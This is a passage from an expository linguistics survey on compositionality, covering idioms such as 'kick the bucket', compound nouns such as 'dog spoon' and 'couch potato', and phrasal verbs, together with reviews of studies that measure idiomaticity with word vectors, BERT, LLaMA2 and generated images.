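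"Pull strings" overgenerates in a different way. Westerståhl adds idiomatic versions of both words to the vocabulary, with "pull" meaning roughly use and "strings" meaning connections, and the ordinary rules combine them. But those rules also combine the idiomatic "strings" with "tie", and "Mary tried to tie several connections" has no sensible meaning. He therefore adds a constraint that allows the idiomatic "pull" and "strings" only when they occur together.

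Westerståhl concludes that idioms pose no particular problem for compositionality. This is convincing as a claim about the bare principle, but less so as an account of how people understand phrases, since nobody could work out from "kick" and "bucket" that someone has died. He accepts this, and says that explaining understanding requires a rule that speakers are familiar with. Crypto-English, in which "Elephants are grey" is about Julius Caesar, also satisfies the bare principle, even though nobody could work out that sentence's meaning from its words.

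### Idioms that divide and idioms that don't

Westerståhl treats "kick the bucket" and "pull strings" separately because linguists had already found that the two behave differently. In *Idioms*, Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994) objected to treating all idioms as non-compositional. In a decomposable idiom, such as "pull strings", each word carries part of the idiomatic meaning. In a non-decomposable idiom, such as "kick the bucket" or "saw logs" (snore), only the whole phrase carries that meaning.

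A neat paraphrase is not enough to show that an idiom is decomposable, as Bargmann (2023), in *Chopping up Idioms*, warns. "Kick the bucket" could be glossed as "lose one's life", but this doesn't make "bucket" mean life. Better evidence comes from grammatical tests that require the noun to have a meaning of its own:

| Test | "Pull strings" | "Kick the bucket" |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "Strings were pulled for Henry" | "The bucket was kicked by Alex" is literal only |
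| Pronoun | "They pulled some strings, but they weren't enough" | "Alex kicked the bucket and Kim kicked it too" is literal only |
| Quantity | "She pulled a lot of strings" | "Alex kicked a bucket" is literal only |
| Adjective | "He pulled some useful strings" | "Alex kicked the cruel bucket" is literal only |

In the pronoun test, "they" can refer to Kim's connections because connections are part of what "pull strings" means. "Kick the bucket" gives "it" nothing to refer to, because no part of dying corresponds to the bucket. Some adjectives can occur inside "kick the bucket", but they apply to the whole idiom, so a senator who "kicks the political bucket" has died politically.

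An idiom can also be easy to guess without being decomposable. Sailer (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Idioms*, notes that some speakers see why "saw logs" means snore, because snoring sounds like sawing. But neither "saw" nor "logs" stands for a part of snoring.

Nunberg and colleagues concluded from the pattern that if an idiom's meaning doesn't divide among its words, the grammar treats the idiom as a fixed block. This fits Westerståhl's atom well. In his system, if the passive rule applies to transitive verbs, the atom has no passive because it behaves like an intransitive verb. If the rule applies to whole verb phrases, the paraphrase "die" can still exclude the passive, since it has none either.

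### How frozen is "kick the bucket"?

German is a problem for this account, as Nunberg and colleagues already knew. The idiom "den Löffel abgeben" (literally "to pass on the spoon") means "to die" and does not seem to be decomposable. Yet it has an ordinary passive, "Hier wurde der Löffel abgegeben" ("someone died here"), and speakers can also move "den Löffel" to the front of the sentence.

Bargmann found that even "kick the bucket" is less rigid in English than the textbooks suggest. On the web, people hope to see places "before I kick my bucket", a scanner "finally kicked its bucket", and several people "kick their respective buckets". He also lists 13 passives, including one from an advertisement for tours of sites "where buckets were kicked, dust was bitten". If the idiom were a single word with spaces in it, speakers shouldn't be able to make "bucket" plural or the subject of a passive.

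Some of his evidence is weaker. He cites progressives, such as fans who "have been kicking the bucket to know" more about Meghan Markle, as uses of the idiom for intense anticipation. These look more like the output of software that swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied text. One contains "perfumed air pocket shower", which was presumably once "scented bubble bath", and "kicking the bucket to know" was presumably once "dying to know". Such software treats the idiom as interchangeable with "die", and the odd results show how inexact that paraphrase is.

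The passives look genuine, but many are jokes, and several play on the phrase "bucket list". Bargmann collected examples without counting how often each form occurs, so they show that the forms are possible but not that they are normal. Speakers also play with parts of single words, as when someone who is not disgruntled claims to be "gruntled". The German passives are harder to dismiss because they aren't wordplay. Bargmann found no examples with a different verb, and "kick the pail" still can't mean die, so this part of the traditional description holds and still supports the argument from synonyms.

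In a chapter written with Sailer, Bargmann proposes to build "kick the bucket" from separate words after all. The idiomatic "kick" contributes an event of dying, and the idiomatic "bucket" contributes the same event again. When the words combine, the grammar collects their contributions and merges duplicates, so "Alex kicked the bucket" reports one death:

∃s die(s, Alex)

Here s is the event, and the formula means "there is an event in which Alex dies". Addition, by contrast, would count the shared contribution twice.

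On this account, the idiom's usual restrictions come from what each construction requires. The subject of an English passive normally refers to something already under discussion, so "The bucket was kicked" is odd without context but acceptable in a passage about death. Several of the web examples come from such passages. German passives have no such requirement, so the German idiom is less restricted. Kay and colleagues had proposed a rival analysis in which "kick" carries the idiom's whole meaning and "bucket" is empty. Bargmann argues that this makes it harder to explain why German speakers can move "den Löffel" to the front for contrast, since a phrase needs a meaning to be contrasted with something else.

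Sailer summarizes the field as showing that decomposability affects how flexible an idiom is, but less directly than Nunberg and colleagues thought. A frozen idiom may still be made up of separate words, with seldom a grammatical reason to move them. Even the words of "kick the bucket" could therefore combine by general rules, as compositionality requires, if we accept a sense of "bucket" that occurs in only one expression.

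### Unusual meanings and predictable partners

These analyses all involve words with unusual meanings and a restriction on which words can occur together. The unusual meanings could plausibly explain the restriction, if speakers memorise a phrase because its meaning is irregular. Socolof, Cheung and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing Idioms* by measuring the two properties separately.

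They call the first property conventionality. To measure it for "boat" in "rock the boat", they take the hidden states that BERT produces for "boat" in other phrases. The average of these, μ, stands for the word's usual meaning. The score is

conv = −(1/n) Σ ‖(Tᵢ − μ) / σ‖

Tᵢ is the hidden state of "boat" in the i-th of the n sentences containing the idiom, and σ is how much each dimension normally varies. The double bars give the length of the resulting vector. A word whose hidden state is far from its usual average gets a very negative score. The score for a phrase is the average of the scores for its two main words.

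The second property, contingency, is how strongly the words of a phrase predict each other. It extends PMI to longer phrases:

cont = log [ p(rock, the, boat) / (p(rock) p(the) p(boat)) ]

The probabilities come from XLNet, another language model, whose input also includes the rest of the sentence and the sentences on either side. For the numerator, XLNet predicts the words one at a time, each given some of the others. For the denominator, it predicts each word with the other two hidden.

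Socolof and colleagues applied both measures to 207 phrases from published lists of idioms, including "kick the bucket", "pull strings" and "hot dog". They found sentences containing these phrases in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. For comparison, they used phrases with the same grammar and one word in common, such as "special grape" for "sour grapes".

They also compared their conventionality scores with ratings from 140 English speakers, who judged how literal words and phrases were on a scale from 1 to 6. Words with higher scores got significantly higher ratings. The check exposed a weakness in the method, which made "spill" look normal in "spill the beans" because about half of the comparison sentences contained another idiom, "spill one's guts". The researchers left "spill the beans" out of this analysis.

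The words in idioms had less conventional meanings than those in their comparison phrases. They were also nearly five times as strongly associated with each other, with contingency 2.25 bits higher on average. But conventionality and contingency were uncorrelated across 314 idioms and comparison phrases (r = −0.037, p = 0.518). "Red tape" and "cut corners" had unusual word meanings and strongly associated words. The words in "rise and fall" were strongly associated but had ordinary meanings, while those in "hit man" had unusual meanings but a weaker association.

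Socolof and colleagues take this as evidence that idioms need no special mechanism. Speakers can use words in unusual senses, as in new metaphors, and can store phrases that occur often, such as "rise and fall". An idiom results when both happen at once. If that is right, showing that people or models store a phrase does not by itself show that its meaning is irregular.

With a sample of this size, a correlation much stronger than 0.15 in either direction is unlikely. However, the measures are somewhat noisy, which would also push the result towards zero. For example, "deliver the goods" came out as conventional and "cold feet" as weakly associated. The phrases were also drawn from lists of idioms and matched comparisons, not sampled randomly from English, and this selection can hide or create a correlation.

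The measures also can't separate decomposable from non-decomposable idioms. A low score for "bucket" shows that BERT represents the word differently in the idiom, but not that "bucket" contributes a piece of the meaning. In idioms such as "rock the boat", words that depended on another word ("boat") were further from their usual meanings than the main words ("rock"), and the difference was largest for verbs and their objects. This unexpected finding bears on how idioms divide, but it may be partly an effect of word order, since the object comes last.

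### A list of exceptions, and patterns that outgrow it

The principle of compositionality is about every complex expression, so strictly speaking a single exception refutes it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But philosophers often dismiss the problem of idioms by saying that a language has only finitely many of them and that compositionality allows finitely many exceptions.

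But the reply is right that the main reason to believe in compositionality is that people understand sentences they have never met, such as one about a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn. This gives us no reason to expect that they can work out "let the cat out of the bag", because everyone who understands that idiom has had to learn it. Learned phrases can serve as building blocks just as learned words do. Westerståhl's proposal formalizes this by adding idioms to the vocabulary as atoms, so they are no longer exceptions to compositionality.

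Treating idioms as a list of learned phrases works only if speakers learn every phrase on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a group of expressions for which this is doubtful: "she cried her eyes out", "laughed her head off", "worked her butt off" and "danced the night away". Each combines a verb with the removal of something hard to remove, and means doing the activity a great deal. The pattern seems to extend to new cases. Someone who has never heard "she typed her fingers off" will probably understand that she typed a lot, even though the phrase would not be on the list and does not literally mean that.

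Exaggeration might explain some idioms, such as "she typed her fingers off". A hearer could work out the literal meaning, recognize that it is false, and infer that the speaker is stressing how much she typed. The grammar would then be regular, and the emphasis would come from the hearer's inference about the speaker. This explanation is less plausible for "danced the night away", which has no clear literal meaning.

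The alternative is that speakers learn the pattern itself, with an open slot for the verb. One could extend Westerståhl's method to cover this by adding a rule that turns the meaning of "type" into "type a great deal". The verb would keep its normal meaning, so new examples would be compositional. But this rule would again overgenerate. People laugh their heads off but don't usually laugh their elbows off, so the rule needs limits, and it is not obvious how speakers learn them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats how people process such expressions as an open question, and allows that the expressions could turn out to violate the principle.

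If the extra rule is acceptable, even these patterns are consistent with the bare principle, because it sets no limit on new atoms, new senses or new rules. Idioms do rule out a single general rule for each grammatical form that works on the everyday meanings of words. No such rule can give "kick the bucket" the meaning "die" and also give the right meaning for "kick the dog". How much this matters depends on how many additions a language needs. On Elmoznino and colleagues' measure, a language with a few thousand idioms is only slightly less compositional than one without them, and far more compositional than one whose speakers must learn every sentence separately.

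## Compound nouns between transparent and idiomatic

A house boat is a boat that someone uses as a house, and a boat house is a building for storing boats. Both compounds contain the same two words, so adding word vectors gives them the same vector, as it did for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Grammar determines who bites whom in those sentences, but it determines much less of a compound's meaning. The second noun normally names the kind of thing, so a house boat is a boat, but nothing in the compound shows how the boat relates to houses.

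### Three dog spoons

The relation between the two nouns can also change with the situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "dog spoon". At a child's party where each spoon has a picture of a different animal, the dog spoon is the one with a dog on it. At another party, it is the spoon that the dogs have slobbered on. When two people are buying a present for a friend who was born in a year of the dog and collects commemorative Chinese spoons, it is the spoon from a year of the dog.

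"Dog spoon" means three different things, even though "dog" and "spoon" have their usual meanings each time and the grammar is the same. If so, no function of the words and the grammar can determine the compound's meaning, and even the weakest of the three claims about compositionality is false. Adding the compound to the vocabulary, as Westerståhl does with idioms, doesn't solve the problem, because people understand "dog spoon" the first time they hear it.

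The meaning of a compound noun must be more specific than "somehow related". Suppose "dog spoon" always meant "spoon somehow related to a dog or dogs", and hearers worked out the rest from the situation. "Toilet paper" would then mean paper somehow related to a toilet, and because that relation holds in both directions, the toilet would also be a "paper toilet". The problem is worse for possessives. Heather is somehow related to every horse in a race, so "Heather's horse won" would be true whichever horse won.

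Another reply adds a silent word to the compound, making it "spoon that bears relation R to dogs". R takes its value from the context, as "he" does. This preserves compositionality, since the three readings of "dog spoon" now differ in one part. It also requires a silent word in every compound, every possessive and every phrase like "green leaf", which could mean a leaf that is green inside or one from the green volume of a set of books. Whether these silent words exist is an empirical question, according to the encyclopedia.

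### Where the relation comes from

Neither reply explains how hearers find the right relation. The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposes an explanation in *Part I* of a collection edited by Pius ten Hacken (2016). If the two nouns mean X and Y, most compounds have the form

[Y_α ; F(…, X, …, α, …)]

Here α is the thing the compound refers to, and F is the missing relation. The formula reads "a Y that stands in relation F to X". For example:

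beef stew = [STEW_α ; MADE-FROM(α, BEEF)]

stew beef = [BEEF_α ; PF(MADE-FROM(STEW, α))]

"Beef stew" and "stew beef" use the same relation between stew and beef, but the first names the stew and the second names the beef. Stew beef also illustrates "proper function" (PF), meaning what something is for, because it is for making stew even if nobody ever cooks it.

Jackendoff lists 13 basic relations that can serve as F, including cause ("sunburn"), resemblance ("marble cake"), location ("window seat") and protection ("mothball"). Many can be reversed, which brings the total into the twenties or thirties. He considers this far too few and adds two ways of making more.

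Hearers can take the relation between the nouns in a compound from the meaning of one of them. A fountain is for liquid to flow out of, so the water in "water fountain" is the liquid. Hearers can also combine several relations. A piano bench is a bench for sitting on while playing the piano. "Sitting" comes from "bench", "playing" comes from "piano", and the basic relation "while" connects them.

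The dog spoons fit this scheme fairly well, although Jackendoff does not discuss them. The spoon with the picture combines location with resemblance. The slobbered-on spoon is like his example "bike girl", which someone once used for a girl who had left her bike in the hallway, in that the relation between the nouns holds only on one occasion. Understanding the spoon given as a present requires knowing what commemorative spoons are for and something about the Chinese zodiac.

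A compound can have more than one correct relation between its nouns. A boxcar could be a railway car that carries boxes, resembles a box or serves as one. Jackendoff suggests that people may store all three relations, since all three apply to the same cars and never conflict.

His account gives a general way to build candidate relations, but choosing among them takes knowledge of the world and of the situation. He accepts this, and compares the choice to how hearers connect one sentence of a conversation to the next. Mitchell and Lapata's formula represents such knowledge with an extra term, K. Compounds need this term, but a sum of two word vectors has no place for it.

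### From "soup bowl" to "couch potato"

People may have to learn part of a compound's meaning even when the compound is transparent. No rule predicts that soup bowls and fish bowls typically have different shapes. In other compounds, a noun loses its usual meaning altogether.

In some of these the noun is metaphorical. A seahorse isn't a horse, and Jackendoff analyses it as an animate thing that resembles a horse and characteristically lives in the sea. The same pattern works for "couch potato":

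couch potato = [PERSON_α ; SIMILAR(α, POTATO) ; CHAR(BE(α, ON COUCH))]

CHAR means "characteristically". "Couch" keeps its usual meaning, and "potato" contributes a resemblance. But neither noun contributes PERSON, so speakers have to learn that part of the meaning. Without it, "couch potato" could equally mean a snack eaten while watching television.

In other compounds, one word contributes nothing to the meaning. Jackendoff calls such words "strawberry" morphemes, after the "straw" in "strawberry", and compares them to the "bucket" in "kick the bucket". The "dog" in "hot dog" is a good candidate. "Hot" fits because people usually eat hot dogs warm, but knowing about dogs doesn't help anyone understand the phrase.

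### Asking people

The words in a compound keep their usual meanings to different degrees, so researchers ask people to rate how literal compounds are. *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns* (Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar, 2011) used the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to collect judgments of 90 English compounds on a scale from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional). Unlike earlier collections, it includes ratings for each noun as well as the whole compound.

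The separate ratings are useful because the two nouns often differ in how literal they are. In "graveyard shift", a work shift through the night, "graveyard" averages 0.38 and "shift" 4.50. "Room" in "engine room" gets the maximum rating of 5. In other compounds the two nouns match, as in "swimming pool", where both are literal, and "cloud nine", where neither is.

Carlos Ramisch and colleagues later added 90 adjective–noun compounds, and Silvio Cordeiro and colleagues extended the collection to Portuguese and French. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) has the largest version with ratings in context, with 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, each in three sentences taken from real text. About ten people rated each English sentence. English compounds that experts had classed as idiomatic had an average rating of 0.95, compared with 2.34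 for partly compositional ones and 4.13 for compositional ones. The Portuguese averages were closer together, at 1.52, 2.46 and 3.61.

An average score can conceal disagreement, since 2.5 could mean that everyone found a compound half transparent or that half the raters gave it 0 and the rest 5. The ratings also measure only whether the nouns keep their meanings, not whether someone could guess the relation between them. Both nouns in "engine room" are literal, but a newcomer to English might take it for a room where people design engines.

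### Predicting the ratings with a cosine

The standard way to predict these ratings is to compare the compound's own vector with the sum of its parts' vectors. Jana, Puzyrev and colleagues (2019), in *On the Compositionality Prediction of Noun Phrases using Poincaré Embeddings*, write the score as

score(w₁w₂) = cos( v(w₁w₂), v(w₁)/‖v(w₁)‖ + v(w₂)/‖v(w₂)‖ )

Dividing each word vector by its length keeps the longer vector from dominating the sum. Researchers treat the compound as a single word during training so that it has its own vector.

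The counts below are invented. Each column shows how often an expression occurs near a certain word.

| Expression | "television" | "lazy" | "butter" | "bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| potato | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| soup | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| potato soup | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| couch potato | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

For "potato soup", dividing the noun vectors by their lengths (5 and 10) gives (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0, 0, 1.4, 1.4). The cosine between this sum and the compound's vector is 0.99. For "couch potato", the sum is (0.92, 0.38, 0.8, 0.6) and the cosine is only 0.61, because the compound's vector has a cosine of 0.86 with "couch" but 0 with "potato".

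This method worked well on Reddy and colleagues' compounds. Using word2vec vectors, Jana and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings on 79 of them. The correlation was 0.70 on 146 compounds from Ramisch and colleagues' enlarged set, but only 0.34 on 780 compounds from another collection, drawn from Wikipedia. The ratings in that collection are coarser because four experts each gave a yes-or-no judgment, which probably explains some of the drop.

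Jana and colleagues improved on these results by adding information about categories. "Art school" and "school" are both educational institutions, whereas "hot dog" shares no category with "hot" or "dog" except very abstract ones such as "physical entity". They collected 27.6 million pairs of a thing and its category by searching text for patterns like "X such as Y", and used them to train a second set of vectors in a curved space that suits hierarchies. On their own, these vectors did worse than word2vec, with a correlation of 0.60 on the first dataset, but combining the two raised the correlations by two to four percentage points.

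### Pictures of couch potatoes

Vectors can also come from pictures. In *A Couch Potato is not a Potato on a Couch*, Kurtyigit, Frassinelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether images help predict how much each noun contributes to a compound's meaning. A search engine is a poor source of such images because it can return the literal sense. For example, Bing's results for "couch potato" include potatoes on couches.

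The researchers therefore generated images of 88 of Reddy and colleagues' compounds and of the nouns in them, using four kinds of prompt. They converted the images to vectors with a vision model, averaged the vectors for each expression, and measured the cosine similarity between each compound and each of its nouns. The table shows the rank correlations between these similarities and human ratings, and the results of methods that don't use images.

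| Basis for the prediction | First noun | Second noun |
|---|---|---|
| Bing images | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Images from the word or compound alone | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Images from sentences containing it | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Images from ChatGPT's definitions | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Images from scenarios written by ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Word2vec | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Word2vec and scenario images combined | 0.62 | 0.59 |
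| ChatGPT's own ratings | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Images generated from the bare compound were useless for this purpose. Images generated from scenarios worked much better, but ChatGPT had already interpreted the idiom in those scenarios, for example as a person lounging on a couch with popcorn during a movie marathon. The image model only had to draw the scene. ChatGPT's own ratings were the most accurate, though the human ratings had been public for years and may have been in its training data.

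The method works well on "graveyard shift". The generated pictures show people working at night, so they resemble the pictures of "shift" (cosine 0.75) far more than those of "graveyard" (0.24). But a low cosine does not always indicate an idiom. An engine room is a room, though not a typical one, and its pictures have a cosine of just 0.45 with those of "room", most of which show living rooms and conference rooms.

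Combining images with text improved the predictions slightly. Kurtyigit and colleagues chose the weights by trying several on the same 88 compounds used for evaluation, which makes the gain look a little larger than it would be on new compounds. But the combination was better than text alone over a wide range of weights, so the images seem to help.

### "Brain" or "silvery material"?

Because its hidden states vary with context, a transformer could in principle represent the idiomatic meaning of "grey matter" where a sentence calls for it. He and colleagues tested this by replacing compounds and measuring how much the vectors changed. They used four kinds of replacement:

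- a true paraphrase, such as "brain" for "grey matter"
- a word-by-word paraphrase, such as "silvery material"
- one of the compound's own words, such as "matter"
- a random two-word phrase of similar frequency

If a model represents the idiomatic meaning of "grey matter", replacing the compound with "brain" should change the vector very little, while replacing it with "silvery material" should change it a lot. For a literal compound such as "economic aid", the true paraphrase ("financial assistance") and the word-by-word one ("budgetary assistance") should both have vectors close to the original.

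The researchers used two measures besides the plain cosine. Affinity is the difference between two cosines:

affinity = cos(compound, true paraphrase) − cos(compound, word-by-word paraphrase)

It should be clearly positive for idioms and near zero for literal compounds. Scaled similarity corrects for models in which all vectors point in similar directions:

scaled similarity = (s − r) / (1 − r)

Here, s is the cosine with a paraphrase and r is the cosine with a random replacement. A result of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the paraphrase is no closer than a random replacement.

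Vectors for whole sentences were almost useless for the test. English sentences averaged 23 words and the replacement changed about two at most, so even a nonsensical replacement left the cosine similarity high. He et al. therefore concentrated on the tokens of the compound itself, averaging their hidden states over the last four layers.

At that level, the true paraphrase was on average no closer to the compound than the word-by-word one, and the average affinity was around zero for every model, from word2vec to BERT and LLaMA2. Affinity should fall as compounds become more literal, but it rose. For BERT in English, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.57. "Video game" had the highest affinity in BERT and "grey matter" the lowest. The highest-ranked idiom, "box office", came 53rd.

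The results for Portuguese were similar, with somewhat weaker correlations. The narrower spread of the Portuguese ratings may explain the difference. Informative sentences gave no better results than uninformative ones such as "This is an eager beaver", which suggests that the models made little use of context here.

He et al. conclude that the models rely on the individual words and represent idiomatic meaning poorly. They describe the models as very similar in this respect, but their examples suggest that LLaMA2 may differ. The table gives the cosine similarity between each paraphrase and the original compound. The true paraphrases are "brain", "hard worker" and "alcoholic courage", and the word-by-word ones are "silvery material", "restless rodent" and "Hollander bravery".

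| Compound | Model | True paraphrase | Word by word | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey matter | BERT | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| grey matter | LLaMA2 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| eager beaver | BERT | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| eager beaver | LLaMA2 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Dutch courage | BERT | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Dutch courage | LLaMA2 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

For both idioms, BERT gave a random phrase a higher similarity score than the true paraphrase, while LLaMA2 scored the true paraphrase higher in every example. LLaMA2's scaled similarity for "grey matter" was 0.42, well above chance. Across all the English compounds, its affinity correlated at only 0.17 with the human ratings, so its bias against idioms was much weaker than BERT's. The individual examples are few and hand-picked, and LLaMA2's average affinity was still near zero, but these results make it doubtful that all the models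 fail equally.

The test itself may also put idioms at a disadvantage. "Brain" is one word, while the word-by-word and random replacements always have two, and a vector can reflect the form of a phrase as well as its meaning. Length can't be the whole explanation, since BERT also ranks the two-word "hard worker" below "restless rodent". Shared words may also be a problem, because the paraphrase of a literal compound often repeats part of it ("research facility" for "research lab"). The pattern remained when He and colleagues removed such cases.

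Averaging the tokens is a problem for LLaMA2 in particular. It processes text from left to right, so half of the average for "grey matter" comes from "grey", which the model processes before it reaches "matter". Measuring at "matter" alone might give a different result.

A few dimensions with very large values can dominate a cosine. When the researchers rescaled the three most dominant dimensions in each layer, most correlations between the new and old results for true paraphrases were above 0.85. These dimensions are therefore unlikely to explain the main finding, but a model could still represent an idiom's meaning in a way that has little effect on the cosine.

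### Do high averages include the idioms?

The results of He and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Nagar and colleagues, who found high cosines between the vectors of nearly 9,000 real compounds and the sums of their parts' vectors. If sums predict those vectors well, they may also predict the vectors of idiomatic compounds.

Nagar and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a compound's vector from the vectors of its two words, u and v. The cosines below are for Google's embedding model.

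| Method | Prediction | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | u + v | 0.85 |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 0.85 |
| Multiplication | each entry of u times the same entry of v | −0.04 |
| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 0.85 |
| Ridge regression | a learned weighted sum of all entries of u and v, for each entry of the result | 0.92 |
| Small neural network | a learned function that need not be linear | 0.87 |

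Dilation stretches v in the direction of u. Multiplication fails badly, probably because the product of two negative entries is positive, so two vectors that both point in a negative direction produce one that points the opposite way.

Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, did best for all three commercial models. Its lead over the neural network is surprising for a linear method, but Nagar and colleagues describe a separate test set only for the network. If they scored the regression on the same compounds they had fitted it to, some of its advantage may come from memorization.

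The regression's lead also shrinks when the methods are judged by how well their predictions can be told apart from chance. The researchers compared each method's cosines with the cosines between random pairs of compounds, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For Google's model, addition scored 0.824 and regression 0.829.

These averages don't distinguish transparent compounds such as "bookstore" from opaque ones such as "hotdog". In an appendix, Nagar and colleagues correlate each compound's additivity with human ratings of how predictable its meaning is. The correlation was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's, 0.22 for Mistral's and −0.11 for BERT. They take the positive correlations to confirm that transparent compounds are close to the sum of their parts and opaque ones are not. But even a correlation of 0.28 means that predictability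 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in additivity, so many opaque compounds must be nearly as additive as transparent ones.

The ratings for individual words were a little more informative. With Google's model, additivity correlated at 0.44 with how much the second word keeps its meaning, but at only 0.16 with how much the first does. Compounds whose second word has lost its meaning, such as "hotdog", therefore tend to be somewhat less additive.

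These correlations are much lower than the 0.80 that word2vec achieved on Reddy and colleagues' compounds. The choice of compounds may explain part of the gap, since word2vec also did badly on the Wikipedia collection. The way the vectors are produced is probably another reason. Word2vec treated "couch potato" as a single word and learned its vector only from the words around it. If that vector is close to the sum of the vectors for "couch" and "potato", the compound occurs in similar contexts to its parts, which is some evidence about its meaning. An embedding model computes the vector for "hotdog" from the letters of "hot" and "dog", so the result can resemble their sum whether or not the model also represents the compound's meaning as a food.

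## Phrasal verbs and the meaning of particles

In "she looked up the number", "looked up" is a phrasal verb meaning to find information, but in "she looked up the chimney", "up" is a preposition that gives the direction she looked. Adding the vectors for "look" and "up" gives the same result for both. It is often unclear whether the particle in a phrasal verb has a usual meaning to keep, whereas both nouns in a compound such as "dog spoon" keep their usual meanings and only the relation between them is missing.

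### Telling particles from prepositions

Word order distinguishes particles from prepositions. A particle can follow the object ("she looked the number up"), and normally has to if the object is a pronoun ("she looked it up"). A preposition comes before its object, so "she looked the chimney up" can only mean that she searched for information about it.

*The aspectual function of particles in phrasal verbs* (Walková, 2013) reviews further tests for telling prepositions from particles. An adverb can come before a preposition, as in "Harry looked furtively over the fence", but not before a particle, so "Harry looked furtively over the client" doesn't work if "look over" means inspect. A preposition can also move to the front of a clause with its object, which a particle can't do, so English allows "the man on whom they called" but not "the man up whom they called".

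Walková argues that most of the many exceptions to these tests follow from meaning. Particles move more freely when they keep their spatial meaning, much as the words of a decomposable idiom move more freely than those of "kick the bucket". "Drop gradually out" is acceptable when it describes pebbles but not when it describes students leaving a course, and speakers can say "down they sat" but not "down he broke". But a particle can sometimes move even without its spatial meaning, as in "out he went like a light", where "go out" means lose consciousness.

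### Directional, aspectual and idiomatic

Linguists commonly divide phrasal verbs into three classes. The tests below are based on a 2002 analysis by Ray Jackendoff, which Walková summarises.

| Class | Example | What the particle adds | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | carry out the box | The direction of movement | A longer phrase can replace the particle: "carry the box out of the house" |
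| Aspectual | eat up the pear | Completion | The meaning is nearly the same without the particle: "eat the pear" |
| Idiomatic | give up smoking | Nothing that one can easily separate | Both tests fail |

Aspect is the way a sentence presents an event in time. "Patty drank coffee" sets no endpoint, while "Patty drank a cup of coffee" does. "Up" has a similar effect in "Elena drank the milk up", where it stresses that none is left. Particles can also show that an activity begins ("start up"), continues ("play along") or happens again ("write over").

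"Give up smoking" fails both tests because "give smoking" makes no sense and no phrase like "up the stairs" can replace "up". "Egg on" fails too, since "egg" doesn't mean "urge" without "on".

The boundaries between the classes are blurred. "Throw away" can describe a direction, but it usually means "get rid of", which is more than throwing plus a direction. In "stand up", the particle adds a direction and also turns a state (standing) into an event with an endpoint. Walková therefore places phrasal verbs on a continuum from free word combinations to idioms.

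Much of this continuum is regular. At least 300 phrasal verbs with "up" alone are compositional. The particle adds a direction in "ride up the elevator", completion in "open up the store", and intensity in "hype up the book". In "polish up the silverware" it adds both completion and intensity. A general rule could cover all of these if it picked the right sense of "up" each time. The particle can also help identify the sense of the verb. For example, "call" takes "up" when it means phone and "out" when it means announce.

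The aspectual "up" works rather like a prefix. Old English used the prefix "for-" in "forbærnan", meaning "burn up", and Slovak still adds a prefix to its verb for "eat" to mean "eat up". English particles had only spatial meanings at first and gained abstract ones from about the twelfth century, while the old prefixes were disappearing. Verbs from Latin mostly don't take particles, perhaps because they already contain a prefix with the same function. This would explain why "eat up" is normal and "consume up" is not.

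### How much do speakers have to store?

Cognitive linguists try to extend this regularity to idiomatic phrasal verbs. *A Cognitive Linguistics analysis of Phrasal Verbs' representation in Distributional Semantics* (Donati and Strapparava, 2023) summarises their view that a particle's abstract senses develop from its spatial sense by metaphor. People think of many scales as vertical, so "up" can also convey improvement ("brush up"), visibility ("turn up") or completion ("fill up"). Studies have found that these explanations help learners of English.

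But explaining a meaning in this way afterwards is easier than predicting it. Goldberg (2016), in *Tuning in to the verb-particle construction in English*, points out that "take it off" can mean undress, while "take it on" doesn't mean dress. Taking someone out can imply a date or a murder. Metaphors can also apply to a whole phrasal verb. Walková describes Dwight Bolinger's 1971 distinction between "load up", where only the particle's meaning is extended, and "rub out an adversary", where the meaning of the whole combination is extended.

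Goldberg argues that in "pull a robbery off", it is simpler to attach the meaning of succeeding to the pair "pull" and "off" than to divide it between them, because each word would have its special sense only when it occurs with the other. Westerståhl needed his constraint on "pull strings" for the same reason, but the pronoun test at least suggests that "strings" has a meaning of its own, and there is no comparable evidence for "off".

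Bhatia, Teng and Allen (2017), in *Compositionality in Verb-Particle Constructions*, investigated how well a computer system could interpret phrasal verbs using general senses of particles. They searched for combinations of 12 particles with verbs from a class of 1,383 words for causing events. In the compositional combinations, they found three broad senses: direction, aspect, and a change between active and inactive, as in "wake him up" and "take down the internet". A system with these senses can interpret a phrasal verb missing from its dictionary.

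The system also has to recognise when the general senses don't apply. Bhatia and colleagues wrote rules for this based on WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For example, the rules classify "sort out" as compositional if WordNet lists it as a synonym of "sort". The rules classified 72% of 18 phrasal verbs correctly, but only 57% of the idiomatic ones. The sample is tiny, but the results don't suggest that dictionary relations are enough to identify idioms.

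Jackendoff and Goldberg both explain phrasal verbs with a mix of rules and stored phrases. According to Jackendoff, speakers build directional phrasal verbs by rule and store idiomatic ones. They can also build aspectual ones by rule, but may store those they use often. Goldberg thinks speakers could store nearly every familiar combination, regular or not, in a connected network.

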